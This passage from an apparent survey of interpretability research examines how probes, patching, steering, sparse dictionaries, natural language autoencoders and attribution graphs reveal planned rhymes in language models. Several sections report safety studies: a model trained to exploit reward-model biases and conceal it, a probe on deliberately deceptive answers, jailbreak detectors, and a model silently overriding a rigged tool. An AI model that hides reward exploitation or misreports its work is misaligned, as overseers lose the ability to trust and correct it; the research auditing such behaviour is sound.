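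The control was a set of similar probes trained on 1,200 passages of general text. These probes did worse the further ahead they had to predict, and at eight tokens they were no better than a unigram baseline, which guesses from overall word frequencies. The newline probe did far better on couplets, where the rhyme word came eight tokens after the newline on average. Activations at a couplet's newline therefore contain information about a later word that activations in ordinary text lack. But "fright" rules out most words as the end of the next line, and ordinary text seldom has a word that restricts another eight tokens later. The control shows that rhymes are unusually predictable, which would be true even if the model had not yet chosen one.

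Comparing positions is more informative. In the largest models, a probe on the newline did better than probes on the second line, the opposite of what we would expect if information about the rhyme simply built up as the word approached. Ma and Rui measured the accuracy gap between the newline and the next token at the layer where it was widest. In Gemma-3, the gap grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it was indistinguishable from zero in models of up to eight billion parameters but clearly positive in the largest model of each family.

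Even this pattern could arise without planning. The newline comes right after "fright", or one comma later, and attention can copy information about that word into it for reasons unrelated to the next line. The newline's activation would then encode the sound of "fright", and a probe trained on a thousand couplets could learn which words tend to follow that sound. The model might still produce the rhyme by attending directly to "fright" instead of the newline, and the probe's score would be the same. The score could also rise with scale just because larger models represent sounds in a form that is easier for a probe to decode.

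### Which models use the newline

Ma and Rui used activation patching to find out where the models get the rhyme from. They wrote five pairs of prompts whose first lines differ only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They ran a model on the "fright" prompt, replaced the activation at one position and layer with the one from the "fear" prompt, and counted how often the new line rhymed with "fear". One successful patch produced "and hoped that someone would appear." Each model wrote 20 completions per pair, or 100 for each position and layer.

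In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word of the first line worked well in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30. Patching the newline became effective at about the same depth, peaking at 63% at layer 33. By then the model has apparently copied the rhyme to the newline, so changing the last word comes too late. The peak's 95% confidence interval is wide, from 48% to 78%, because the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%.

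No other model showed a clear effect at the newline. Ma and Rui also patched all the layers at a position together, and measured the percentage of lines that took the new rhyme:

| Model | Last word patched | Newline patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

Replacing the last word's activation with zeros, or with an activation from an unrelated sentence about the weather, almost never produced the new rhyme, so disruption alone doesn't explain the effect. Steering showed the same pattern as patching in the largest model of each family. Steering at the newline in layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3-27B produced the intended rhyme 85% to 95% of the time.

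Ma and Rui then looked for the attention heads that move information about the rhyme to the newline in Gemma-3-27B. Patching one head at a time had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly each attends from the newline to the last word. Patching the top three together still had almost no effect, but patching the top five, all in layers 28 and 30, changed the rhyme in 46% of lines.

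A stricter version of the experiment isolated the route from the last word through these heads. The researchers changed only the last word's activation, recorded what the five heads then wrote at the newline, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise unaltered run. This changed the rhyme 57% of the time, which is about 90% of the effect of replacing the newline's whole activation at the layer where that works best. Randomly chosen heads had no effect. The 90% is a rough estimate because it comes from only five prompt pairs, but a few heads clearly account for much of the effect.

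In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe can read the coming rhyme at the newline, but changing the newline almost never changes the rhyme. Someone who used only probing would have concluded that all three of the largest models plan at the newline.

### Steering rhymes and answers in 23 models

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters for both forward and backward planning. They reach a broader conclusion, calling implicit planning "a universal mechanism" that appears even in the smallest of these models.

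Their main dataset has 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight". To steer from one family to another, they took the difference between the average activations in 85 training lines from each and multiplied it by 1.5. They added the result at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline, at whichever layer worked best. Steering at the last word worked in every model. In nearly all of them, the steered second line rhymed with the new family about as often as an unsteered second line rhymed with the first line. Only Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B responded strongly at the newline. This agrees with Ma and Rui, who did not test Gemma2.

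Maar and colleagues tested for backward planning, in which the coming rhyme also shapes the words before it, by deleting the first line and the last word of the second, then asking the model to supply the missing word. For example, if a model had written "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick", they tested whether it would still produce "trick", or another word with that sound, after seeing only "And stood for years, enduring every". All 23 models restored the rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme nearly as often as normal lines led to the original one. In one example, Gemma2 9B normally followed "Soaring above" with "where true joy will sing", but when steered towards "-ight" it wrote "bathed in a golden light".

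The test shows that the words before the rhyme help prepare for it, but not how early that preparation starts. The phrase "the day and the" on its own makes "night" likely, so a model could improvise most of a line and set up the rhyme only in the last few words. Maar and colleagues found signs of this in Gemma2 9B. In four couplets, transferring the outputs of two attention heads from a steered run to an unsteered one recovered 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the next word. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affect the choice of word only near the end of the second line. Using a different method on Qwen3, Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in couplets.

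The last-word result also has a simpler explanation. A vector that turns "-ick" into "-ain" at the word "brick", especially in an early layer, may just make the model treat the first line as ending in "-ain". The model would then complete the couplet by its usual method, whether or not that involves planning. Steering at the newline is stronger evidence of a stored rhyme because it leaves the original word in place, but it works in only two of the model sizes tested.

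In the second task, question answering, Maar and colleagues paired nouns that take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart". They steered the models towards one noun at the end of a question about the other. Answers shifted towards the new noun, and the article changed from "an" to "a" before the noun appeared. This happened in all 23 models, but when a question strongly suggested one answer, steering produced the new noun much less often than asking about it directly did. The simpler reading applies here too, because the vector comes from questions about hearts and may change the model's representation of what the question is about.

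A smaller experiment on Gemma3 27B tested another alternative, that the model chooses the grammar first and fits an answer to it. After "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", the model normally answers that there "are 3". With steering towards an answer of one, it wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When the researchers supplied the word "is" instead of steering, the model never wrote "1", so steering must have affected the number directly and not only through the verb. Steering worked unusually well on this question, however. Across all the test questions whose answer was three, it produced the new verb in 9.4% of cases and the new number in 9.0%.

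### What no effect at the newline rules out

We can learn more from a near-zero patching effect than from a failed probe. Patching replaces the entire activation, so the result doesn't depend on whether the rhyme is encoded linearly, in an XOR-like code or in a form nobody has thought of. Patching all layers at once also removes the need to guess the right one. If Llama-3.1-70B took its rhyme from the newline alone, patching would have changed far more than 2% of the lines.

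The result does not rule out a plan at another position. The model might select "night" as soon as it processes "fright", and store that plan at "fright". Patching there replaces both the word and any plan stored with it, so the large effect at that position is equally consistent with early planning and with selecting the rhyme just before writing it. A plan could also form halfway through the second line. Ma and Rui found no effect when they patched a few tokens at the start of that line, but the rhyme usually comes several tokens later.

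It also does not show that a model ignores the newline. When Ma and Rui patched the newline, the original rhyme word was still in place one or two tokens earlier, and a model that attended to both positions might still rhyme with that word. Maar and colleagues tested both positions in Gemma3 27B by blocking later tokens from attending to them. The model still rhymed well when they blocked only the last word or only the newline, and it failed only when they blocked both. Blocking the newline alone would therefore have made it look unimportant, even though Gemma3 27B is the one model in which Ma and Rui found that it matters.

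### One word, chosen in advance by the researcher

Both studies look for one kind of plan, the choice of a rhyming word. Ma and Rui's prompts differ only in their last word, and their score counts only rhymes, so their method would not detect a planned image, joke or sentence structure. Rhyme suits these methods because a researcher knows roughly where the planned word will fall and can check it against a pronouncing dictionary. Few other writing tasks make a plan so easy to locate and check. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) studies events in a story instead of words, and it too treats reading a future event from the activations and changing events by steering as separate questions.

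Even for rhymes, it may be a mistake to look for a single word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer two models towards either "night" or "light", which belong to the same rhyme family. Steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, a weaker effect than steering between families had. At the end of the first line, these models may represent the rhyme sound but not yet a specific word.

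These methods are also poorly suited to detecting search, which involves considering more than one candidate. Ma and Rui trained their probes on the word the model finally wrote, much as the Sokoban probes were trained only on the direction a box eventually took. If a model had considered "light" and "sight" before writing "night", the probe would still have been trained to ignore them. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues looked for such alternatives, and *Before the Choice* (2026) reports that activations in several tasks preserve information about correct continuations the model did not use. It warns that the model may have worked out these alternatives during that run, that it may simply represent how the parts of the task are related, or that the decoder may have learned to reconstruct the alternatives itself.

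## Sparse dictionaries and other ways to list features without naming them first

The rhyme experiments could detect only the kind of plan that the researchers had thought of. A sparse autoencoder, like those trained on the Sokoban network, learns a dictionary of features and rebuilds activations from it without needing labels. Researchers then work out what each feature represents. The dictionary could in principle include a feature for a planned joke, or for a rhyme that the model considered and rejected, even if nobody had looked for one.

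### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder takes an activation $h$ and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary. The dictionary can have many more features than $h$ has entries.

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature also has a direction $d_i$, a list of numbers as long as $h$. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength and adds up the results:

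$$\hat{h} = \sum_i z_i d_i + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength, which pushes most features to zero. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes this version and a common alternative, the top-k autoencoder, which keeps only the $k$ largest strengths and drops the penalty. Both versions assume that a large body of text covers a huge number of concepts but any one passage involves only a few.

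Suppose an activation is $(3, 4)$ and the dictionary has three directions, $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, with all offsets at zero. The strengths $(3, 4, 0)$ rebuild the activation perfectly, and so do $(0, 0, 5)$, because $5 \times 0.6 = 3$ and $5 \times 0.8 = 4$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0.7 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so training favours using the third feature alone.

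That answer might be wrong. The network might have stored 3 units of "rhymes with fright" and 4 units of "scene after dark" separately. If the two often occur together in this proportion, the dictionary can reduce the penalty by learning one feature for both, which a researcher might label "night". The reconstruction error is zero either way, so it can't reveal the mistake.

To label a feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. Usually a language model does this by comparing texts that activate the feature strongly with texts that activate it weakly, then proposing a description. Researchers then check how well the description predicts the feature's strength on other texts. Peng and colleagues say there is no agreed way to choose the example texts. A narrow description can fit the texts that activate the feature most strongly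 but miss those that activate it moderately.

A transcoder has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder but a different target. It reads the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, so it minimises

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(h) - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the prediction. An autoencoder's features describe what is present at one point in the network, whereas each transcoder feature links something the MLP reads to something it writes. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain why this helps. An autoencoder feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so anyone who traces one feature's influence on another through an MLP can end up with an unmanageably large circuit. Transcoder features are easier to join into circuits.

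### What the researcher still has to choose

| Choice | Linear probe | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | A label chosen before training | A label given to each feature after training |
| Form | One linear direction per label | Linear directions, only a few active at once |
| Place | A layer and certain positions | A layer, usually at every position |
| Data | Labelled examples | A large unlabelled collection |
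| Number of features | The number of labels | Set by the researcher, along with $\lambda$ or $k$ |

With a sparse dictionary, researchers don't need to choose a label in advance, but they still have to make the other choices in some form, and each one can cause them to miss a plan. In the XOR example, where a bit of the plan is 1 when exactly one of two units is on, a dictionary would probably find a feature for each unit. A researcher would still have to notice that the plan depends on the combination.

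A sparse dictionary can miss a plan that the network spreads thinly across many directions. Suppose an activation has eight features at strength 2 and a plan that adds 0.2 along each of 25 other directions, all at right angles to one another. A top-k autoencoder with $k = 8$ will use all eight places on the strong features. Those features contribute $8 \times 2^2 = 32$ to the activation's squared length and the plan contributes $25 \times 0.2^2 = 1$, so the dictionary can account for 97% of the squared length and leave out the whole plan. A linear probe trained to detect this plan could add up all 25 small contributions.

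A search process is harder still to capture, because an ordinary autoencoder processes one activation at a time. In the Sokoban network, a dictionary might contain one feature for "box down" and another for "box right", and both might be active when two routes compete. But the routes compete by weakening each other from one tick to the next, so a researcher would have to infer the competition from a sequence of activations or from the weights. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe turn-averaged autoencoders, which pool a whole turn of a conversation. Pooling might make a faint but steady plan easier to detect, though it would also obscure the order in which options appeared and disappeared.

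### Where simple probes do better

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes work better when trained on dictionary features. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. For each task, they trained ordinary probes on Gemma-2-9B's activations and other probes on the 16 or 128 dictionary features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

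They then imagined a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on a validation set. With plenty of balanced data, this practitioner would choose a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but having that option slightly lowered the average score on the final test. Dictionary probes also didn't help when data were scarce or unbalanced, and they did worse than ordinary logistic regression when some labels were wrong or the test examples differed from the training ones.

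In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure in detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that were not in the probe's training data. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect. No single dictionary feature could fit even the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did noticeably worse on the new jailbreaks. Further training of the dictionary on chat data closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

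Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the rebuilt activations. These did worse on the new jailbreaks than probes trained on the originals, so the dictionary had discarded relevant information. Bushnaq (2024) had estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing one layer's activations with those rebuilt by one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq warned that a dictionary could miss half or even 90% of a model's features while the standard measure of prediction error rose only slightly.

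Smith and colleagues offer two explanations for their result. The model may represent harmful intent as a single concept that the dictionary failed to learn, or it may have no such concept, in which case the probe succeeded by combining many others. A network might likewise represent a plan, such as "the box will end up on the left target", only as a mixture of many features. In that case, a targeted probe may be a better way to find the plan than a dictionary.

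### Finding concepts nobody asked for

Peng and colleagues reply that these tests all start from a known concept. Researchers who know what to detect can train a probe, and they can get a model to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge by asking it to. Peng and colleagues argue that dictionaries are better suited to finding concepts nobody has specified, and they support this with two lines of work.

The first line of work uses dictionaries to find what makes some headlines more popular than others, or what distinguishes the speeches of the two parties in the US Congress. The dictionary decomposes numerical summaries of the texts, and researchers pick out the features that predict popularity or party. This can generate good hypotheses about headlines, but it reveals little about how a network reaches a decision. The second line of work looks inside language models as they do arithmetic or write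 poems, and Peng and colleagues list "Rabbit" among the features found this way. This is much closer to planning, but it doesn't show that a dictionary was the best way to find the feature. People using probes have also thought to look for planned rhymes.

Smith and colleagues found one benefit of using a dictionary. It revealed that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as ending in brackets, which nobody had set out to test for. They removed these differences, but they think they could have found the problem without a dictionary, given more time. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that simpler methods were as good as a dictionary at finding faults in datasets.

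*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports a harder test of discovery. A version of Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained on fabricated documents about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. For instance, it put chocolate in recipes because the documents claimed that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. An AI agent then had to investigate the model and discover that it was exploiting known flaws in reward models.

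A dictionary trained on general text didn't reliably help the agent. It had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. In an earlier version of the test, agents succeeded with a dictionary trained partly on the fabricated documents and failed with one trained without them. So the researchers didn't need to know the concept's name, but they did need to include texts about it in the dictionary's training data.

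Peng and colleagues have a good explanation for why dictionaries do worse when the concept is known. The evidence that dictionaries do better when it is unknown is weaker, and the audit counts against that claim. A search for a plan could easily run into the same trouble. A dictionary might list features for a carrot, an animal and a rhyme in "-abbit" but none for the plan that connects them.

### Readable features in a random network

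A feature can have a clear label even if the network never learned it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries fitted to language models with random weights with dictionaries fitted to trained models. The two often received similar scores for how easy their features were to describe.

A random network preserves some of the structure in its input, which is why a probe can read handwritten digits from an untrained image classifier. Text is also highly structured, so a dictionary trained on a random language network might contain a feature that responds to lines ending in "fright". The word "night" often appears a line later in the examples, so someone might label the feature "planning to write night", although a random network can't plan anything. A fair test would compare the trained network with a copy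 that has random weights, and then check whether changing the feature changes the rhyme.

Other researchers doubt that a separate dictionary is necessary. The usual argument for one is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so individual neurons respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for this. Almost none of the last layer's neurons in an early image classifier were easy to interpret, but at least 99% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), finds that MLP neurons in language models can also have short, accurate descriptions.

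In the Sokoban network, too, single channels identified the next move better than the dictionary's features did. If this is true generally, researchers could avoid the information lost in reconstructing activations. They would still have to recognise a neuron's role in a plan, and labels based on the examples that activate it most strongly could mislead them in the same way.

### Dictionaries aimed at plans and probes

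Chess researchers have tried to adapt dictionaries to planning. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, trained them on pairs of game lines, one better than the other, to separate the features the lines share from those that distinguish them. This addresses a limitation of ordinary dictionaries, which process positions one at a time. But the researcher still makes part of the choice that dictionaries were supposed to remove, by deciding beforehand that the plan will show up in the difference between good and bad lines. The evidence that the features concern plans was mostly qualitative. Lin and colleagues' more recent work on Leela, described earlier, instead compares the features that contribute to the network's top two moves.

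A dictionary can also help to explain what a probe is reading. If $w$ is the probe's direction, its reading of an activation is approximately

$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i z_i \,(w \cdot d_i)$$

apart from a constant, so each feature makes its own contribution. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used this to study a probe that reads whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B. The prompt told the model to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They ranked 16,384 features by how closely they aligned with the probe, then ranked them again by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in each one. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists.

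Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer on 13% of the statements, and removing 54 such features changed it on 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%. The gap was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other: the shared features changed 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features 8.5%. Almost all the changes were from "True" to "False", so removing the features seems to have pushed the model towards one answer without making it more honest.

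Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of the answers. Tiwari and colleagues also chose 16 features by how much each contributed to the probe's reading, taking into account how active each feature was. Removing those 16 changed 17.6% of the answers. The features that mattered were in the probe, but its weights alone didn't identify them. The study covers only one model and one main task, and the dictionary's reconstruction left out about a fifth of the signal.

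Researchers could split the rhyme probes in the same way. In Llama-3.1-70B, a probe can predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the newline, but patching those activations almost never changes what the model writes. If the features the probe uses respond to the sound of "fright" and removing them has no effect, the probe is probably detecting the first line rather than a plan for the second.

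### From activations to sentences

Some methods skip the dictionary and convert activations directly into words. Anthropic's Jacobian lens estimates how small changes at a middle layer affect later computation, averages these effects over many examples, and uses the result to list the words associated with an activation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), also in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that discards noisy groups of examples and recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. The words listed are single tokens, so a plan with no one-word name would be hard to recognise.

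A natural language autoencoder produces whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, also at Anthropic, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives one activation and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The two copies train together to minimise

$$\lVert h - R(t) \rVert^2$$

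where $t$ is the description and $R(t)$ is the rebuilt activation. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning and earns more reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. The finished systems explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. To make it readable, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it predicted the next words of a passage. The verbalizer therefore starts out tending to describe what is likely to come next. When a description mentions a later word, that may reflect this tendency as well as the activation.

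The method has nevertheless led researchers to things they weren't looking for. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected faulty training data and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. Probably no one would have thought to train a probe for this in advance.

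In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 as the answer to a sum, and Opus reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and a separate method that traces influence between features supported this. In the audit of the model that exploited reward models, agents using the descriptions could find the root cause without access to the training data, a setting where the dictionary had been little help. The comparison was somewhat uneven, though, because the verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already reflected the fabricated documents.

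### A rabbit in the description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on a planned rhyme. They gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the newline between the two lines, the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They then ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the results to steer the model at the newline.

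With a strong enough push, "rabbit" disappeared, and about half the time the line ended in "mouse" or "house" instead. Some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text didn't change Opus's rhyme. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when made at a layer where earlier work had located the plan.

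The steering result is weaker evidence of a plan than it may seem. The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering vector may just have made that word more likely, as the researchers acknowledge. The verbalizer is also a copy of a model that can write couplets, so it could have guessed "rabbit" even if the activation carried only the information that the line was about a carrot and ended in "grab it". A better test would use couplets that the model completes with an unexpected rhyme. If that rhyme appeared in the descriptions instead of the obvious one, guessing would be a poor explanation.

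Some evidence suggests that guesswork is a real problem. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examined earlier methods and found results consistent with the verbalizers drawing on their own knowledge instead of the activations. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the training objective itself, because a description can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Similarly, "the tall doctor by the window" may lead someone to the right person even if that person is a nurse.

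Many of the descriptions contain false statements. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. They could check only statements about the input text, not statements about what the model was planning. In their systems, the rate of false statements stayed roughly level during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that the rate rose in the models it studied, even as the descriptions became more useful for prediction.

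Descriptions that mention several options need careful interpretation. When a system prompt rewarded even numbers and the user asked for an odd one, the descriptions suggested that Opus was weighing both. This could be a step in a search, but a verbalizer might also write "odd or even" because it can't distinguish which option an activation favours, even if the model isn't uncertain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their method describes what an activation encodes at one point and can't reveal the algorithm a model uses. A series of descriptions might show candidates appearing and disappearing, but researchers would need other methods to find out what eliminated them.

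Even so, the large laboratories have moved towards tools of immediate practical use. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). The team had long aimed to break networks down into interpretable parts and explain how they work together, but it now concentrates on research that could help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which Lindsey argues makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring techniques that inspect activations directly. Lindsey adds that investigations of unwanted behaviour, such as attempts by models to cover up disallowed actions, often depend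 on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

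## Attribution graphs: tracing a planned word through the model

Researchers who find a "rabbit" feature in a model still need to know what activated it and what it then changed to tell whether the model used it to write a line of verse. An attribution graph maps these influences for a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) set out the version of the method that most later work follows. Its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and the couplet about the carrot.

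### From a model to a graph

The researchers begin by training a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k \leq \ell} W_{k \to \ell}\, a_k$$

where $a_k$ holds the strengths of the features that read from layer $k$, and $W_{k \to \ell}$ holds what they write to layer $\ell$. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token.

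If the researchers replaced the MLPs with this transcoder alone, its errors would build up from layer to layer. On a test that left out the easiest tokens, an 18-layer model with its MLPs replaced this way chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. So for each prompt, the researchers add error terms equal to the difference between the real MLP outputs and the transcoder's predictions. They also record the model's attention patterns, meaning how much each position draws from every other, and the factors by which the model rescales the residual stream, and hold both fixed at those values.

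The result is a "local replacement model" that gives the same output as the original on that one prompt. With attention and rescaling fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's strength times a constant. The graph has a node for each active feature, prompt token, error term and likely output, and an edge for each direct effect.

### Calculating one edge

The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

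$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's strength and $w_{s \to t}$ is the constant. To find the constant, the researchers follow what the source writes through the fixed parts of the model and measure how much of it the target reads.

Suppose the source is a feature for the sound "-it", with a strength of 4 at the word "it", and the target is a "rabbit" feature at the newline. Real residual streams have thousands of numbers per position, but two are enough here. For each unit of strength, the source writes $(1, 2)$ at "it". One attention head gives "it" half of its attention and copies what it finds, so $(0.5, 1)$ arrives at the newline. Rescaling divides this by 2, leaving $(0.25, 0.5)$. The target reads the stream with the weights $(2, 1)$, so

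$$w_{s \to t} = 2 \times 0.25 + 1 \times 0.5 = 1, \qquad A_{s \to t} = 4 \times 1 = 4$$

Suppose the "rabbit" feature also receives 3 from features for carrots, 1 from an error term and −2 from a feature that inhibits it, for a total input of 6. If its threshold is 5, it is active with a strength of 6. Without the sound feature, its total input would be 2 and it would be off.

A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. They ignore the signs and convert each node's incoming edges into shares. Here the sound feature supplies $4 / (4 + 3 + 1 + 2)$, or 40%, of the input to "rabbit". If "rabbit" in turn supplies half the input to the final output, the path through both has a strength of $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$. With these shares in a table $N$, the sum over paths of every length is

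$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots$$

The researchers keep the nodes and edges that most influence the output. The default settings remove about nine in ten nodes, which reduces the behaviour the graph explains by roughly a fifth.

Dozens or hundreds of nodes usually remain, and the researchers group them by hand into "supernodes". In one prompt, where the task was to complete an acronym, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. The researchers grouped these features together because all that mattered for the task was that the word starts with D.

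The graph describes the replacement model, so the last step is to test it on the original model. When Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph has one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". They labeled and grouped the features before measuring such effects. They trust changes in the output more than changes in other features, because their intervention method guarantees some of the feature changes.

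### A rabbit at the newline

For the carrot couplet, Lindsey and colleagues traced back from the last word of the second line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Much of the influence ran through the newline before that line. Features active at "it" fed rhyme features at the newline, which fed features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". These then fed features at the end of the second line that promote the word "rabbit".

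When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, Haiku wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they suppressed the features for both words and added a "green" feature from another poem, it wrote a line ending in "green", which doesn't rhyme. They repeated this intervention at each token, and it affected the final word only at the newline.

The planned word also shaped the words before it. In a separate graph for "like", the "rabbit" features at the newline promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" changed this wording to suit "habit". The "rabbit" representation meets both conditions in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, because it causes the later word and the text leading up to it.

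The researchers tested whether the result held beyond one couplet by injecting "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," Haiku normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." One sample line for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so that feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

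The 70% measures how well an intervention at the newline can control the ending, not how often Haiku plans without intervention. The researchers found planned-word features in only about half the poems they examined, and they couldn't tell whether Haiku had improvised the others or the transcoder lacked the right features. If Haiku planned every poem, the method's coverage would be about 0.5. With that coverage, even prior odds, and the false-positive rate of 0.05 used earlier, finding no planned word in a poem would lower the probability of planning only to about 0.34.

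Lindsey and colleagues describe Haiku as considering multiple alternatives. Two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", were active together, and removing one led the model to use the other. Competing routes in the Sokoban network behave similarly. But the published account doesn't establish how the model evaluates the two words against each other, so it doesn't show the full search process of generating, evaluating and selecting candidates.

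The graphs are also badly suited to showing rejected candidates, because by default they include only active features. If the model had briefly favoured "cabbage" and then suppressed it completely, no "cabbage" node would appear. Ameisen and colleagues met this problem when studying why Haiku declines to answer questions about unfamiliar people. Features for known names switch off "can't answer" features, so the graph for a known name leaves them out. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". To find a rejected rhyme the same way, someone would first have to think of a second prompt in which the model didn't reject it.

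### Expecting improvisation

The researchers had not expected to find a plan. Lindsey and colleagues write that they "initially hypothesized" that the model improvised, combining features for meaning with features for rhyme at the end of the line to pick "rabbit". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the team "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead".

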